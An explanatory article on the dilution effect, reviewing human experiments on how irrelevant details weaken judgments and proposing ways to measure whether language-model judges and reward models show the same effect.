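# The dilution effect in reward models and language model judges

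## The dilution effect and automated judges

The dilution effect is people's tendency to give useful evidence less weight when it comes with irrelevant details. In the usual example, people predict a student's grades. Those who learn only that he studies 3 hours a week predict poor grades, and those who learn only that he studies 31 hours predict good ones. In both cases, people who also learn how many plants he keeps make more moderate predictions.

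Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, credit the example to experiments by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley in the early 1980s. In their own version, the student, Robert, plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month, describes himself as cheerful and has never dated one person for longer than two months. The undergraduates who screened these details beforehand judged them useless for predicting grades. Participants could ignore anything they found useless and were told to predict an average of about 3.0 if nothing helped. "The middle" was therefore about 3.0, and the irrelevant details moved both high and low predictions toward it.

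The question also applies to AI because language models now do much of the grading of other language models. The answers they grade are full of material that has no bearing on quality, such as unrequested background or a remark about the weather. If model graders show the same effect as people, they will give a correct answer less credit when it includes such material and penalize a wrong answer less. No published study has yet run the student experiment on a model grader, so this remains an open question.

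### Diagnostic and nondiagnostic information

Diagnostic information is more likely if one answer is true than if the other is, so it should change a judgment. Nondiagnostic information is equally likely whichever answer is true, so it should not. In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) give the example of an athlete's doping test. The result matters to whether the athlete may compete, but the color of the trousers the athlete wore to the test does not.

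The likelihood ratio makes the distinction exact. It states how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives for two competing hypotheses, then needs one line:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. When the ratio is one, the two are equal.

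Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, describes two cases from an imaginary criminal trial. In the first, suppose the jurors think guilt and innocence equally likely, then learn that the perpetrator left type A blood at the scene and that the defendant has type A blood, as do half of the possible suspects. The match is certain if the defendant is guilty and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of guilt rise to 2 to 1. In the second, the suspects all come from a conservative town where one voter in ten supports the liberal candidate, and the jurors learn that the defendant does. Unless liberals are more prone to the crime, the probability of learning this is 0.1 whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of guilt should not change.

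How much evidence should change the odds depends only on its likelihood ratio, not on how rare the evidence is. In another of Lempert's hypothetical cases, one in 500 assailants is a heroin addict, compared with one in 1,000 people who never assault anyone. Addiction is very rare in both groups, but learning that someone is an addict should still double the odds that they are an assailant.

Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, describe an early experiment by Shanteau with two boxes of beads, one holding 70% white and 30% red, the other the reverse. The probability of drawing two white beads is 0.49 from the mostly white box and 0.09 from the other, a ratio of about 5.4. If the boxes were equally likely at the start, the probability of the mostly white box rises to 84%. A white bead followed by a red one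 has a probability of 0.21 from either box, so further mixed pairs should not change the estimate. The participants' average estimate nevertheless fell from 69.3% after two white beads to 60.6% after two mixed pairs.

The likelihood ratio can be calculated exactly for beads, but for sentences it depends on which hypotheses are compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murder suspect whom a witness saw driving into a small town. The prosecution says he came to kill, and the defense says he came to visit his mother. The sighting fits both stories equally well, but it still bears on whether he committed the murder, because he could not have done so without being in town. Similarly, a paragraph on the history of a theorem may be irrelevant to whether a proof is correct but quite relevant to whether the answer is concise. A detail about a student can also favor neither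 high grades nor low ones and still suggest average grades, in which case it would be sensible to move a prediction toward the middle. Tetlock and Boettger had a separate group of raters check their items for this.

### Judges and reward models

A language model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score answers or to choose the better of two. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), its prompt typically contains the user's question, one or more answers, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts for two formats, which researchers call pointwise and pairwise. The pointwise prompt instructs the judge to reason step by step and then rate a single answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The pairwise prompt shows the judge two answers to the same question and instructs it to choose the better one.

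A reward model gives each answer a single number, and it learns how to do so from preference data. A record of preference data holds an instruction, two answers to it and a label for the preferred one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains why developers rely on such records: nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so comparisons serve as a proxy. The statistical model that turns comparisons into numbers dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives it as

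P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the two rewards enters. A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88% that people prefer A, and a difference of 1 to 73%. Adding the same amount to both rewards has no effect at all.

A prompted judge's criteria are in its prompt, where a user can change them or add an instruction to disregard irrelevant material. A reward model's criteria depend on its training data, and an ordinary reward model has no obvious place for such an instruction. It also usually gives no explanation for its scores.

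The boundary is not sharp, however. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes both generative reward models, which write out a rationale, and reward models that output only a number. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds as judges and calls them generative and discriminative.

Judges score answers to benchmark questions that have no single right answer. Developers also use them inside running systems to pick the best of several candidate answers. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) is about small judges that check each step as it happens and decide whether to allow it.

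The oldest way to use an automated judge in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, train a reward model on human preferences, then adjust the language model, now called the policy, by sampling answers from it and rating them with the reward model. By 2026, prompted judges often supplied the reward directly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) name preferences and rubrics (lists of explicit criteria) as the two dominant forms of supervision when correctness can't be checked automatically.

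Papers differ in how they turn a judge's output into a reward. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge grades one criterion at a time as yes, part or no, and the reward is a weighted sum of these grades. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests both single scores and pairwise comparisons. In the pairwise version, an answer's reward is its average win rate against the other answers in its group. Pairwise training took roughly six times as long as training with single scores.

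*MatrixReward* (2026) uses the same model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reward a smaller model during training and then to grade the result on four benchmarks. In such a setup, a judge with a weakness for irrelevant detail would pass that weakness on to the smaller model and then fail to detect it when grading.

### Dilution, directional bias and distraction

Suppose a judge gives a correct answer 8 out of 10 and a wrong answer to the same question 4. If adding the same irrelevant paragraph to both answers changes the scores to 7 and 5, the judge shows the dilution effect. Both scores have moved toward the middle, so correctness makes less difference than before.

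If the scores become 9 and 5, the judge shows a directional bias, meaning that an irrelevant feature raises or lowers scores regardless of the answer's quality. The paragraph raised both scores by a point and left the difference between them unchanged. Most research on judges concerns this kind of bias. Zhou and colleagues catalogue judges' preferences for answers that are longer, cite authorities, or are full of specific figures and technical terms. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network operations center, where a biased judge might favor a long, vague troubleshooting guide over the one command that fixes the fault.

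An irrelevant fact can shift a judgment in one direction, weaken the effect of the relevant evidence, or do both. Lempert remarks that the defendant's politics might anger conservative jurors. Their anger would push them toward conviction regardless of the other evidence. The same fact might instead make the blood match seem less telling, by adding to a mixed picture of the man. In the example of the two answers, scores of 8 and 6 would show both effects, because the average has risen by a point and the difference has halved.

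Vivid detail can distract a grader, which is a different problem from dilution. If an answer opens with a gruesome anecdote, the grader may miss the arithmetic error in its last line. In dilution, the grader notices the error but gives it too little weight. The plants and the tennis are useful examples of dilution because they are so dull that they are unlikely to have made anyone forget the 3 hours of study.

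The word "dilution" can cause a similar confusion, because papers on language models also use it for the difficulty of finding relevant text among filler. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tests "context dilution" by surrounding a legal question with uninformative prose, to see whether a model can still locate the question and attend to it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), dilution means placing the source that a judge needs among 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents. This lowered the judge's recall, the share of real errors it caught, by 2 to 5 percentage points. A judge could do well on both tests and still underweight evidence that it had easily found.

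### Why a fair average is not enough

In the example of pure dilution, the irrelevant paragraph leaves the average of the two scores at 6 but reduces the spread, the difference between the scores of the good and the bad answer, from 4 points to 2. Anyone who checks only whether the paragraph raises or lowers the average will wrongly conclude that the judge ignores it. Because judges' scores vary from one run to the next, a smaller spread makes it more likely that the bad answer will outscore the good one. On a coarse scale, the two answers may tie.

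Judges often spread their scores poorly even without added detail. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that some judges gave average ratings between 7 and 8 to answers rejected in the reference preferences. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared pairs of passages for their relevance to a query. They seldom preferred the worse passage consistently, but they often failed to distinguish the two, and 24% to 45% of the comparisons ended in a tie.

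Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much this harms the choice between answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring answer was selected. Across all prompts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But much of that agreement came from prompts where the candidates were all good or all bad, which didn't help the judge choose among them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. An answer that was one point better than its rivals on the reference scale received a score only 0.18 points higher from the judge, on average. The judge gave both answers the same score in about 67% of pairwise comparisons, and its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would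 have achieved.

Landesberg added no irrelevant details, so the compression had some other cause, and a small spread in a judge's scores is not enough to show dilution. Part of the problem was the scoring format. The judge could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg showed the judge two answers side by side and asked which was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The judge could distinguish many of the answers that had received the same score separately.

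## What experiments on people found

Experiments on people have given mixed results on how common the dilution effect is. Small studies in the 1970s and 1980s found it, and in some the effect was large. In 2022, a much larger study repeated the grade-prediction task and found no dilution. Other recent experiments have found the effect in different tasks, including judgments of moral character and a fictional theft investigation.

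### The first studies

The earliest evidence comes from experiments with beads and urns, where the right answer can be calculated using probability theory. Hotaling and colleagues report that participants' estimates in Shanteau's bead experiment were too cautious from the start, and that each uninformative pair of beads moved them further from the correct answer.

Troutman and Shanteau published another urn experiment in 1977. Participants knew what each urn contained but saw samples that the experimenters had chosen in advance, according to *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026). Uninformative samples again moved estimates toward 50%.

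Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) and Zukier (1982) then tested the effect with descriptions of people instead of beads, such as the student with his plants. According to Tetlock and Boettger, the irrelevant details sometimes made predictions much less extreme. The explanation at the time was that a lazy student who keeps plants seems less like the typical failing student than one who is only lazy. These studies were closer to everyday judgment, but only other people's opinions establish that plants are irrelevant to grades, whereas the contents of an urn prove that a mixed pair of beads is uninformative.

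### Having to justify a judgment

Tetlock and Boettger asked whether the dilution effect is stronger or weaker when people expect to justify their answers. Earlier experiments had found that this expectation, which psychologists call accountability, made people less overconfident and less attached to first impressions. But Tetlock and Boettger predicted that it would make the dilution effect stronger.

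The study's 160 undergraduates each predicted the grades of a student, Robert, and rated how likely a psychotherapy patient, David, was to be a child abuser. The rating scale ran from 1 to 11, where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else. The useful evidence about David was either that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, or that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a local school. The irrelevant details included that he had an IQ of 110, had injured his back skiing and liked jokes.

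The experiment varied three factors, giving 16 combinations with 10 people in each. Half of the participants expected to have to justify their answers. The useful evidence supported a high prediction for half of the participants and a low one for the rest. Participants saw this evidence in one of four forms: alone, with irrelevant details, with further evidence for the same conclusion, or with evidence against it.

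Before reading anything, the accountable participants learned that researchers would interview them about how they form impressions of others, and signed a form that allowed taping. The researchers assured the others that nobody, including the experimenter, could trace their answers. Everyone had five minutes to write down their thoughts about each description before making a prediction.

The middle of the scale was 3.0 for grades and 6 for child abuse. The table gives the average distance of predictions from that midpoint, so a smaller number means more moderate predictions.

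| Information | Grades, confidential | Grades, accountable | Child abuse, confidential | Child abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful evidence alone | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With opposing evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

When answers were confidential, the irrelevant details removed 45% of the distance for grades and 38% for child abuse. When participants expected an interview, the details removed 82% in both cases. These participants made almost the same moderate predictions whether they read irrelevant details, such as Robert's tennis and cheerfulness, or real evidence against their conclusion, such as that a student who studies 31 hours a week finds his courses boring.

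Participants who had to defend their predictions moderated them only when the description also contained details that weren't useful. When they saw only the useful evidence, their predictions were at least as extreme as other participants', and more extreme when that evidence was supporting. This suggests that they weren't simply choosing a safe answer near the middle.

Tetlock and Boettger's explanation is that accountable people work harder to use everything they have read, and participants' written thoughts support this. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. A third inferred from his occasional tennis that he had a lot of energy and would therefore do well.

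Two coders also rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for how many interpretations a participant considered and how far the participant connected them. When participants saw only the hours of study, accountable participants scored no higher than the others (1.35 against 1.40). When they also saw irrelevant details, accountable participants scored higher (2.10 against 1.50). Among people who saw irrelevant details about Robert, those with more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46). Among people who saw supporting evidence, those with more complex thoughts made less moderate predictions, but this correlation of 0.25 was not statistically significant on its own.

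Complex thinking probably explains only part of the accountability effect. When Tetlock and Boettger controlled for it, the correlation between accountability and the extremity of grade predictions weakened from −0.36 to −0.21, and the result for child abuse was similar. The coders may have measured complexity too crudely to capture its full influence, or accountability may also work in some other way.

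The finding is relevant to language model judges because many are prompted to write out their reasoning before giving a score. This is meant to make grading more careful, but having to comment on an answer might also lead a judge to base its score partly on details it would otherwise have ignored.

### Two failures to replicate

In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade task with a preregistered plan and 796 participants, about five times as many as Tetlock and Boettger had. Participants saw information that suggested either a low or a high grade average, alone or with irrelevant details such as the student's description of himself as cheerful. Highhouse and colleagues found no evidence of dilution and concluded that the effect "is not as robust as has been claimed".

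The urn results conflict too. LaBella and Koehler (2004) used a task like Troutman and Shanteau's, but their participants largely ignored neutral evidence when they revised their estimates step by step, according to Albertazzi and colleagues.

Small samples could explain part of the conflicting findings about grades. Among participants whose answers were confidential, Tetlock and Boettger's basic comparison was between 20 people who saw irrelevant details and 20 who did not. With groups that small, only a large difference is statistically significant, so studies that report an effect tend to overstate it.

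The choice of details may also matter. Tetlock and Boettger selected a single set of four irrelevant items for each case. Highhouse and colleagues used stimulus sampling, drawing on a range of materials so that the result would not depend on a few of them. If only certain details dilute predictions, a study with a fixed set could find a strong effect that disappears across a wider range. Peters and Rothbart give a reason to expect this in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They argue that irrelevant details change a prediction by making the person seem a better or worse example of a category, such as "lazy student". A detail that fits the stereotype could then make the prediction more extreme.

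Tetlock and Boettger's procedure may also have encouraged moderate answers. They gave participants five minutes to write about the description, which prompts people to find something to say about tennis. They also named a grade to give if nothing in the description helped, so participants who were unsure what to do with the details had an obvious number to move toward.

The conflicting results with urns are harder to explain. Troutman and Shanteau's participants showed the dilution effect even though they, too, gave their estimates in sequence. People should find it easier to recognize a neutral piece of evidence, and leave their estimate alone, when evidence arrives one piece at a time.

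### Moral character

McHugh and Igou (2025), in *The Moral Dilution Effect*, ran four studies with 2,535 participants in total. The participants judged the character of people who had behaved well or badly, based on descriptions that sometimes included irrelevant information. Overall, the irrelevant information led participants to judge those who had behaved well less favorably and those who had behaved badly less harshly.

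McHugh and Igou tested and rejected the explanation that people go easier on wrongdoers because a few ordinary facts make them seem more human. That explanation also would not account for why good actors lost some of their credit. They found that dilution was more robust for bad actors than for good ones. If judges of written answers showed the same asymmetry, irrelevant material would help bad answers more than it hurt good ones, and the average score would rise as the spread of scores fell.

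### Resetting to even odds

Albertazzi and colleagues used a story but kept the precision of the urn experiments. In a laboratory at the University of Siena, 379 participants had to work out which of two possibilities was true and report a probability after each of ten pieces of evidence. They earned more money for more accurate reports.

In the story version, one of two suspects is responsible for a series of thefts in a small town. Each clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the real thief, a 30% chance of pointing to the other suspect and a 25% chance of pointing to neither. A clue that points to a suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5 in favor of that suspect's guilt. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 60% after one such clue and to 77% after three that point to the same suspect. A clue that points to neither has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change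 the estimate. In an example from the story's introduction, an artist had sketched both suspects from eyewitness descriptions, but the portraits looked too much alike to help.

A second group read the same story, but saw a message that there was no new information in place of each irrelevant clue. A third group watched colored and white balls come out of an urn with the same probabilities, with the white balls as the uninformative draws. Everyone knew the probabilities, including that the uninformative evidence was equally likely either way.

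Participants changed their estimates after 76.3% of irrelevant clues in the story, 63.6% of white balls and 61.7% of no-information messages. The average size of the change on a scale from 0 to 1, counting unchanged estimates as zero, was 0.142 in the story, 0.103 with the urn and 0.051 with the messages.

The last figure is a baseline. People evidently reconsider their answers even when told that nothing new has happened, so about a third of the change in answers during the story might have occurred without any clue. These averages also ignore the direction of change, so a participant who became more certain after an irrelevant clue counted the same as one who became less certain.

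After an irrelevant clue, many participants moved their reports to exactly 0.5, even if they had been fairly sure of one suspect. Albertazzi and colleagues call this a belief reset. They compared each person's reports with several rules for updating beliefs, and a rule with resets fitted best for 36.7% of participants in the story, 21.6% with the urn and 8.9% with the messages. When the earlier clues favored one suspect by a margin of one to four, resets were 15 to 28 percentage points more common in the story than with the messages. The story also produced more resets than the urn, but the difference at each margin was small enough to be due to chance.

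A person who reports 50% might only mean that the latest clue favors neither suspect. To test this, Albertazzi and colleagues looked at reports after the next clue that named someone. Suppose a participant went from 80% to 50% and then saw another clue against the same suspect. The new estimate should be about 86% if the participant still believed 80%, and 60% if the belief had really dropped to 50%. In the story, reports differed from the estimate based on the earlier belief by an average of 18.9 percentage points, in the direction of the reset, and from the estimate based on 50% by 3.8 points. With the urn, the figures were 15.6 and 1.7. Participants could see the full history of clues in every round, so they had not just forgotten it.

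Resets can produce the same average as the usual picture of dilution, in which everybody gives the evidence somewhat less weight. This happens if, for example, a third of people discard everything they have learned and the rest don't change their judgments at all. It could also happen with a language model judge that ignores an irrelevant paragraph in most answers and gives the others a middling score, so detecting it would require looking at the individual scores.

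### Colors and faces

Two experiments looked for similar effects in perception, where nobody has to interpret a verbal description. Kohl, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, showed 47 people a flickering grid of blue and orange pixels and asked which color was more common. White pixels made up between none and half of the grid. For some participants they replaced colored pixels, while for others the grid grew to fit them and the number of colored pixels stayed the same. Participants were less confident and less accurate when there were more white pixels.

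This is weaker evidence for dilution than it first appears, because the white pixels may distract people by making it harder to see which color is more common.

Hotaling and colleagues had 19 students decide which of two family patriarchs a face resembled more. The top and bottom halves of each face could be strong or weak evidence for either family. When the halves were in their normal position, the students combined the evidence fairly well. When the experimenters shifted the halves apart, dilution was greater. The diluting half was weak evidence for the right answer, so it should have made the students more certain. The term "dilution effect" often covers this case, but a test that uses weak evidence can't establish how people treat evidence with no value.

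### Products, trials and audits

In the marketing paper *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002) found that irrelevant information weakened consumers' belief that a product would deliver a benefit they wanted, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant.

People may believe less in a product's benefit after reading extra information either because the information dilutes the evidence for the benefit or because it makes the product less appealing whatever the evidence. Igou and Bless, in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, avoided this ambiguity by giving some participants favorable information about a product and others unfavorable information. Irrelevant details reduced the difference between the two groups' judgments, which a general dislike of the details would not do. Igou and Bless attribute the effect partly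 to people's assumption that whatever someone tells them is relevant.

Madsen and colleagues tested dilution using a legal case based on a real killing in Paris. Their 185 participants estimated the probability that the defendant, Siem, had assaulted the victim, then read further evidence and estimated it again. The useful evidence was that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute about drugs. Half of the participants also read that he walked with long strides and liked funny, brightly colored clothes.

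When the information had no named source, belief in Siem's guilt rose by 9.3 points after the useful evidence alone and by 4.8 points when irrelevant details were included. When the information came from witnesses, belief rose by 7.4 points after the useful evidence alone and fell by 1.4 points when the irrelevant details were included. Across both versions, the irrelevant details had a statistically significant effect on how much people changed their minds.

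Some of this difference may be accidental. The participants who received the irrelevant details without a named source started out more convinced of Siem's guilt, at 64% compared with 61%. They finished at 69%, less than a point below those who read only the useful evidence. In the version with witnesses, the person who described Siem's clothes was also unreliable, and participants may have held this against the prosecution as a whole.

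A second experiment with 100 people supports that suspicion. This time, participants estimated how convinced a jury would be. When a reliable witness reported the threats and an unreliable one then described the clothes, the estimate fell from 72% to 64%. When the witnesses swapped roles, it barely changed, from 56% to 59%. The clothes were equally irrelevant both times, but the estimate started lower when the unreliable witness reported the threats, so there was less to dilute.

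Auditing is a third area where researchers have reported dilution. Madsen and colleagues quote the psychologist Markus Kemmelmeier, who cites a review by Waller and Zimbelman (2003) as evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. Auditors have to consider that the people who give them information may want to deceive them, so they have less reason than participants in an experiment to assume everything they read is relevant.

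### Vivid evidence

Unlike a defendant's taste in clothes, photographs of a victim's injuries can provoke strong emotions. Albertazzi and colleagues cite two studies of legal judgments (Douglas and colleagues, 1997; Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) as evidence that vivid material can influence people even when it is formally irrelevant. This influence makes vivid evidence a danger in court, but not necessarily an example of dilution.

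To tell the difference, an experimenter would need a strong case and a weak case against the defendant, each with and without the photographs. A directional bias would raise the conviction rate in both cases, whereas dilution would bring the two rates closer together.

Anger at the defendant would bias jurors in one direction, toward conviction, because there is no obvious reason it would help a defendant who faces strong evidence. Shock might also distract jurors from a weakness in the prosecution's case, which would again favor conviction. A gruesome photograph is therefore a poor choice for testing dilution. If an experiment used one and found more convictions, researchers could infer little about whether jurors gave the other evidence too little weight.

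Madsen and colleagues used dull details, but their experiments have a similar limitation. All of the useful evidence pointed toward guilt, so a detail that made people more sympathetic to Siem would have produced the same result as one that diluted the evidence against him.

### The size and reliability of the effect

A rough estimate from Tetlock and Boettger's test statistics is that, when answers were confidential, irrelevant details moved predictions toward the middle by about 1.1 standard deviations for grades and 0.7 for child abuse. Psychologists would call the first effect large and the second medium to large. But each group had only 20 people, so the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, roughly 0.4 to 1.8 for grades and 0.1 to 1.3 for child abuse.

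A study that divides 796 people evenly between two conditions has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and it will almost certainly detect one of 0.4. Highhouse and colleagues should therefore have found the effect on grades even if its true size was at the bottom of Tetlock and Boettger's range. The larger study's result is unlikely to be due to bad luck. Either chance helped produce the early results, or they depended on the particular details and procedures of those studies.

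The evidence is better for some other judgments. McHugh and Igou found dilution for both good and bad actors, across a larger total sample than Highhouse and colleagues used. Albertazzi and colleagues had fewer participants but a stricter test, since everyone knew that the irrelevant clues had no value. Many people reset their beliefs anyway. The rule without resets still fitted more participants in the story than the rule with resets (46.9% versus 36.7%), so many people can apparently ignore an irrelevant clue.

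Researchers therefore have no standard human figure to compare a language model judge with. The losses of 38% and 45% in Tetlock and Boettger's confidential groups are the nearest equivalent, but the larger study suggests that the true figure for grades is much closer to zero.

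## Measuring dilution separately from other effects

A test for dilution needs at least four scores for each question. The tester takes a good answer and a bad answer, makes a copy of each, and adds the same irrelevant detail to both copies. The judge scores all four versions. Researchers call this a crossed design because the good and bad answers each appear with and without the detail. Tetlock and Boettger used the same design, with hours of study as the relevant information and tennis and cheerfulness as the irrelevant details.

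The test needs both a good and a bad answer because the good answer could lose points either through dilution or because the judge penalizes the detail. The bad answer's score distinguishes the two, since it would rise under dilution and fall under a penalty.

### Spread, dilution index and average shift

The dilution index is the share of the spread (the good answer's score minus the bad answer's) that disappears when the detail is present:

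dilution index = 1 − (spread with detail ÷ spread without detail)

The average shift shows whether the detail raises or lowers scores overall:

average shift = average of the two scores with detail − average without detail

This reference introduces the dilution index, which is not an established statistic. The index is 0 if the detail leaves the spread unchanged and 1 if the judge no longer scores the good answer higher than the bad one. A negative index means the detail widened the spread.

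The losses of 45% and 38% in Tetlock and Boettger's confidential groups are similar measures, but they depend on a midpoint given in the instructions. A judge's prompt rarely includes one, and the judge's typical score may be well above the middle of the scale. The spread doesn't need a midpoint because it compares the two answers with each other.

The table shows three possible results on a 10-point scale. Each arrow runs from the value without the detail to the value with it.

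| Result | Good answer | Bad answer | Spread | Dilution index | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 8 → 7 | 3 → 4 | 5 → 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Directional bias | 8 → 8.5 | 3 → 3.5 | 5 → 5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Mixture, or a ceiling | 9 → 9.4 | 3 → 5 | 6 → 4.4 | 0.27 | +1.2 |

The last row has two possible explanations. The detail may both dilute the evidence and make the judge more generous. Or it may add two points to any answer, but the good answer can't rise that far on a scale that stops at 10. The tester can distinguish these by adding a mediocre answer that scores 6 without the detail. If the ceiling explains the result, this answer should rise the full two points, to 8. If dilution is compressing all the scores by the same proportion, it should rise only to about 7.2.

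### Probabilities and log odds

Some judges report a probability that an answer is correct. Percentage points are a poor unit for these, because the same evidence moves a probability by different amounts from different starting points. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 takes a probability from 50% to 90%, but it takes 90% only to about 99%. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule removes the problem:

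log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

On this scale, a piece of evidence always adds the same amount, called its weight. Suppose the evidence with a ratio of 9 raises a judge's probability from 50% to 90%, and irrelevant detail then lowers it to 75%. The odds have fallen from 9 to 3. Since log 3 is half of log 9, half the weight of the evidence is lost and the index is 0.5. In percentage points, the loss would look smaller, at 15 of the 40 points gained.

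Measuring in percentage points can also make a directional bias look like dilution. For example, a judge might give a good answer a 90% chance of being correct and a bad answer 10%. If a detail triples the odds for both, the probabilities become 96% and 25%, so the gap narrows from 80 points to 71 even though it stays the same in log odds.

Even with the right scale, a tester needs the score for the same evidence without the irrelevant detail. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared changes in language models' log odds with the log likelihood ratios implied by the models' own probabilities. For a perfect Bayesian, the two would be equal, giving a slope of 1. The models they list, which had up to 15 billion parameters and no training as assistants or judges, had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48. At a slope of 0.48, evidence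 that should take a model from 50% to 90% takes it only to about 74%. That is almost the same as the diluted figure of 75%, even though no irrelevant detail was added.

The index also doesn't show which of the two judgments is wrong. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, ran five experiments with objectively correct answers and found the usual gap. Participants were fairly accurate when useful and useless evidence came together, but they overestimated the useful evidence when it came alone, perhaps because they filled in the missing evidence in a biased way. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes the same pattern in people who judged likelihood ratios directly.

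A judge could behave similarly. If the correct probability is 90%, and the judge reports 95% without the detail and 90% with it, the index is about 0.25 even though the detail made the judge more accurate. When a question has a correct probability, the tester should compare both reports with it. Most written answers have no correct score to compare with, so the index can show that the detail changed how the judge used the evidence, but not that the original score was right.

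### Whole-number scores

Whole-number scores can hide a small dilution effect. Before it writes a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible score. If it gives 8 a probability of 70% and 7 a probability of 30%, the average is 7.7. If irrelevant detail changes these to 55% and 45%, the average falls to 7.55, but the most likely score is still 8. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistency in judges' scores and uses the average instead.

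*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using a judge's most likely score with using the average of its score distribution. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied in 17% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 35% with Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The average picked the better answer in about 70% of those ties. A finer scale didn't reliably reduce ties, and GPT-4o's rose to 20% with 99 possible scores.

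The average is less useful when a judge reasons in writing before it scores, because by the end of its reasoning it usually puts most of the probability on one number. For GPT-4o's scores of single answers, the standard deviation of the probabilities was 0.103 of the scale without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Most of the uncertainty then comes from which reasoning the judge writes, so the tester has to run the whole process several times.

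All four versions also need the same scoring prompt. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) found that judges' scores are highly sensitive to the score range in the prompt. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with Roman numerals, and between 16% and 23% of GPT-4o's scores changed, depending on the dataset.

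### Pairwise choices

A pairwise judge does not score each answer separately, so the tester records how often it chooses the good answer. Dilution pulls this rate toward 50%. If the judge chooses the good answer in 90% of runs without the detail, and in 75% when both answers contain it, the index, calculated from log odds, is again 0.5. A rate of 100% has no finite log odds, so the two answers in each pair must be close enough in quality that the judge sometimes chooses the bad one.

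Adding the detail to both answers largely cancels any directional bias, because neither answer gains an advantage. To measure the bias, the tester adds the detail to one answer at a time. Suppose the good answer wins 96% of runs when only it contains the detail and 75% when only the bad answer does. In log odds, these rates are about equally far above and below the original 90%, as a pure preference for the detail would produce.

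Results may not carry over between pairwise comparison and absolute scoring. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), distracting features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

A judge's choice can also depend on the order of the answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini favored whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. If a judge relies more on position when answers are cluttered, the rate at which it prefers either answer will also drift toward 50% when averaged over both orders. The tester should therefore check whether the choices follow position before attributing the drift to dilution.

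### Reward scores

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero for each prompt, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards (*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory). Their unit is also a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model by assuming, among other things, that the logistic distribution has a scale of 1.

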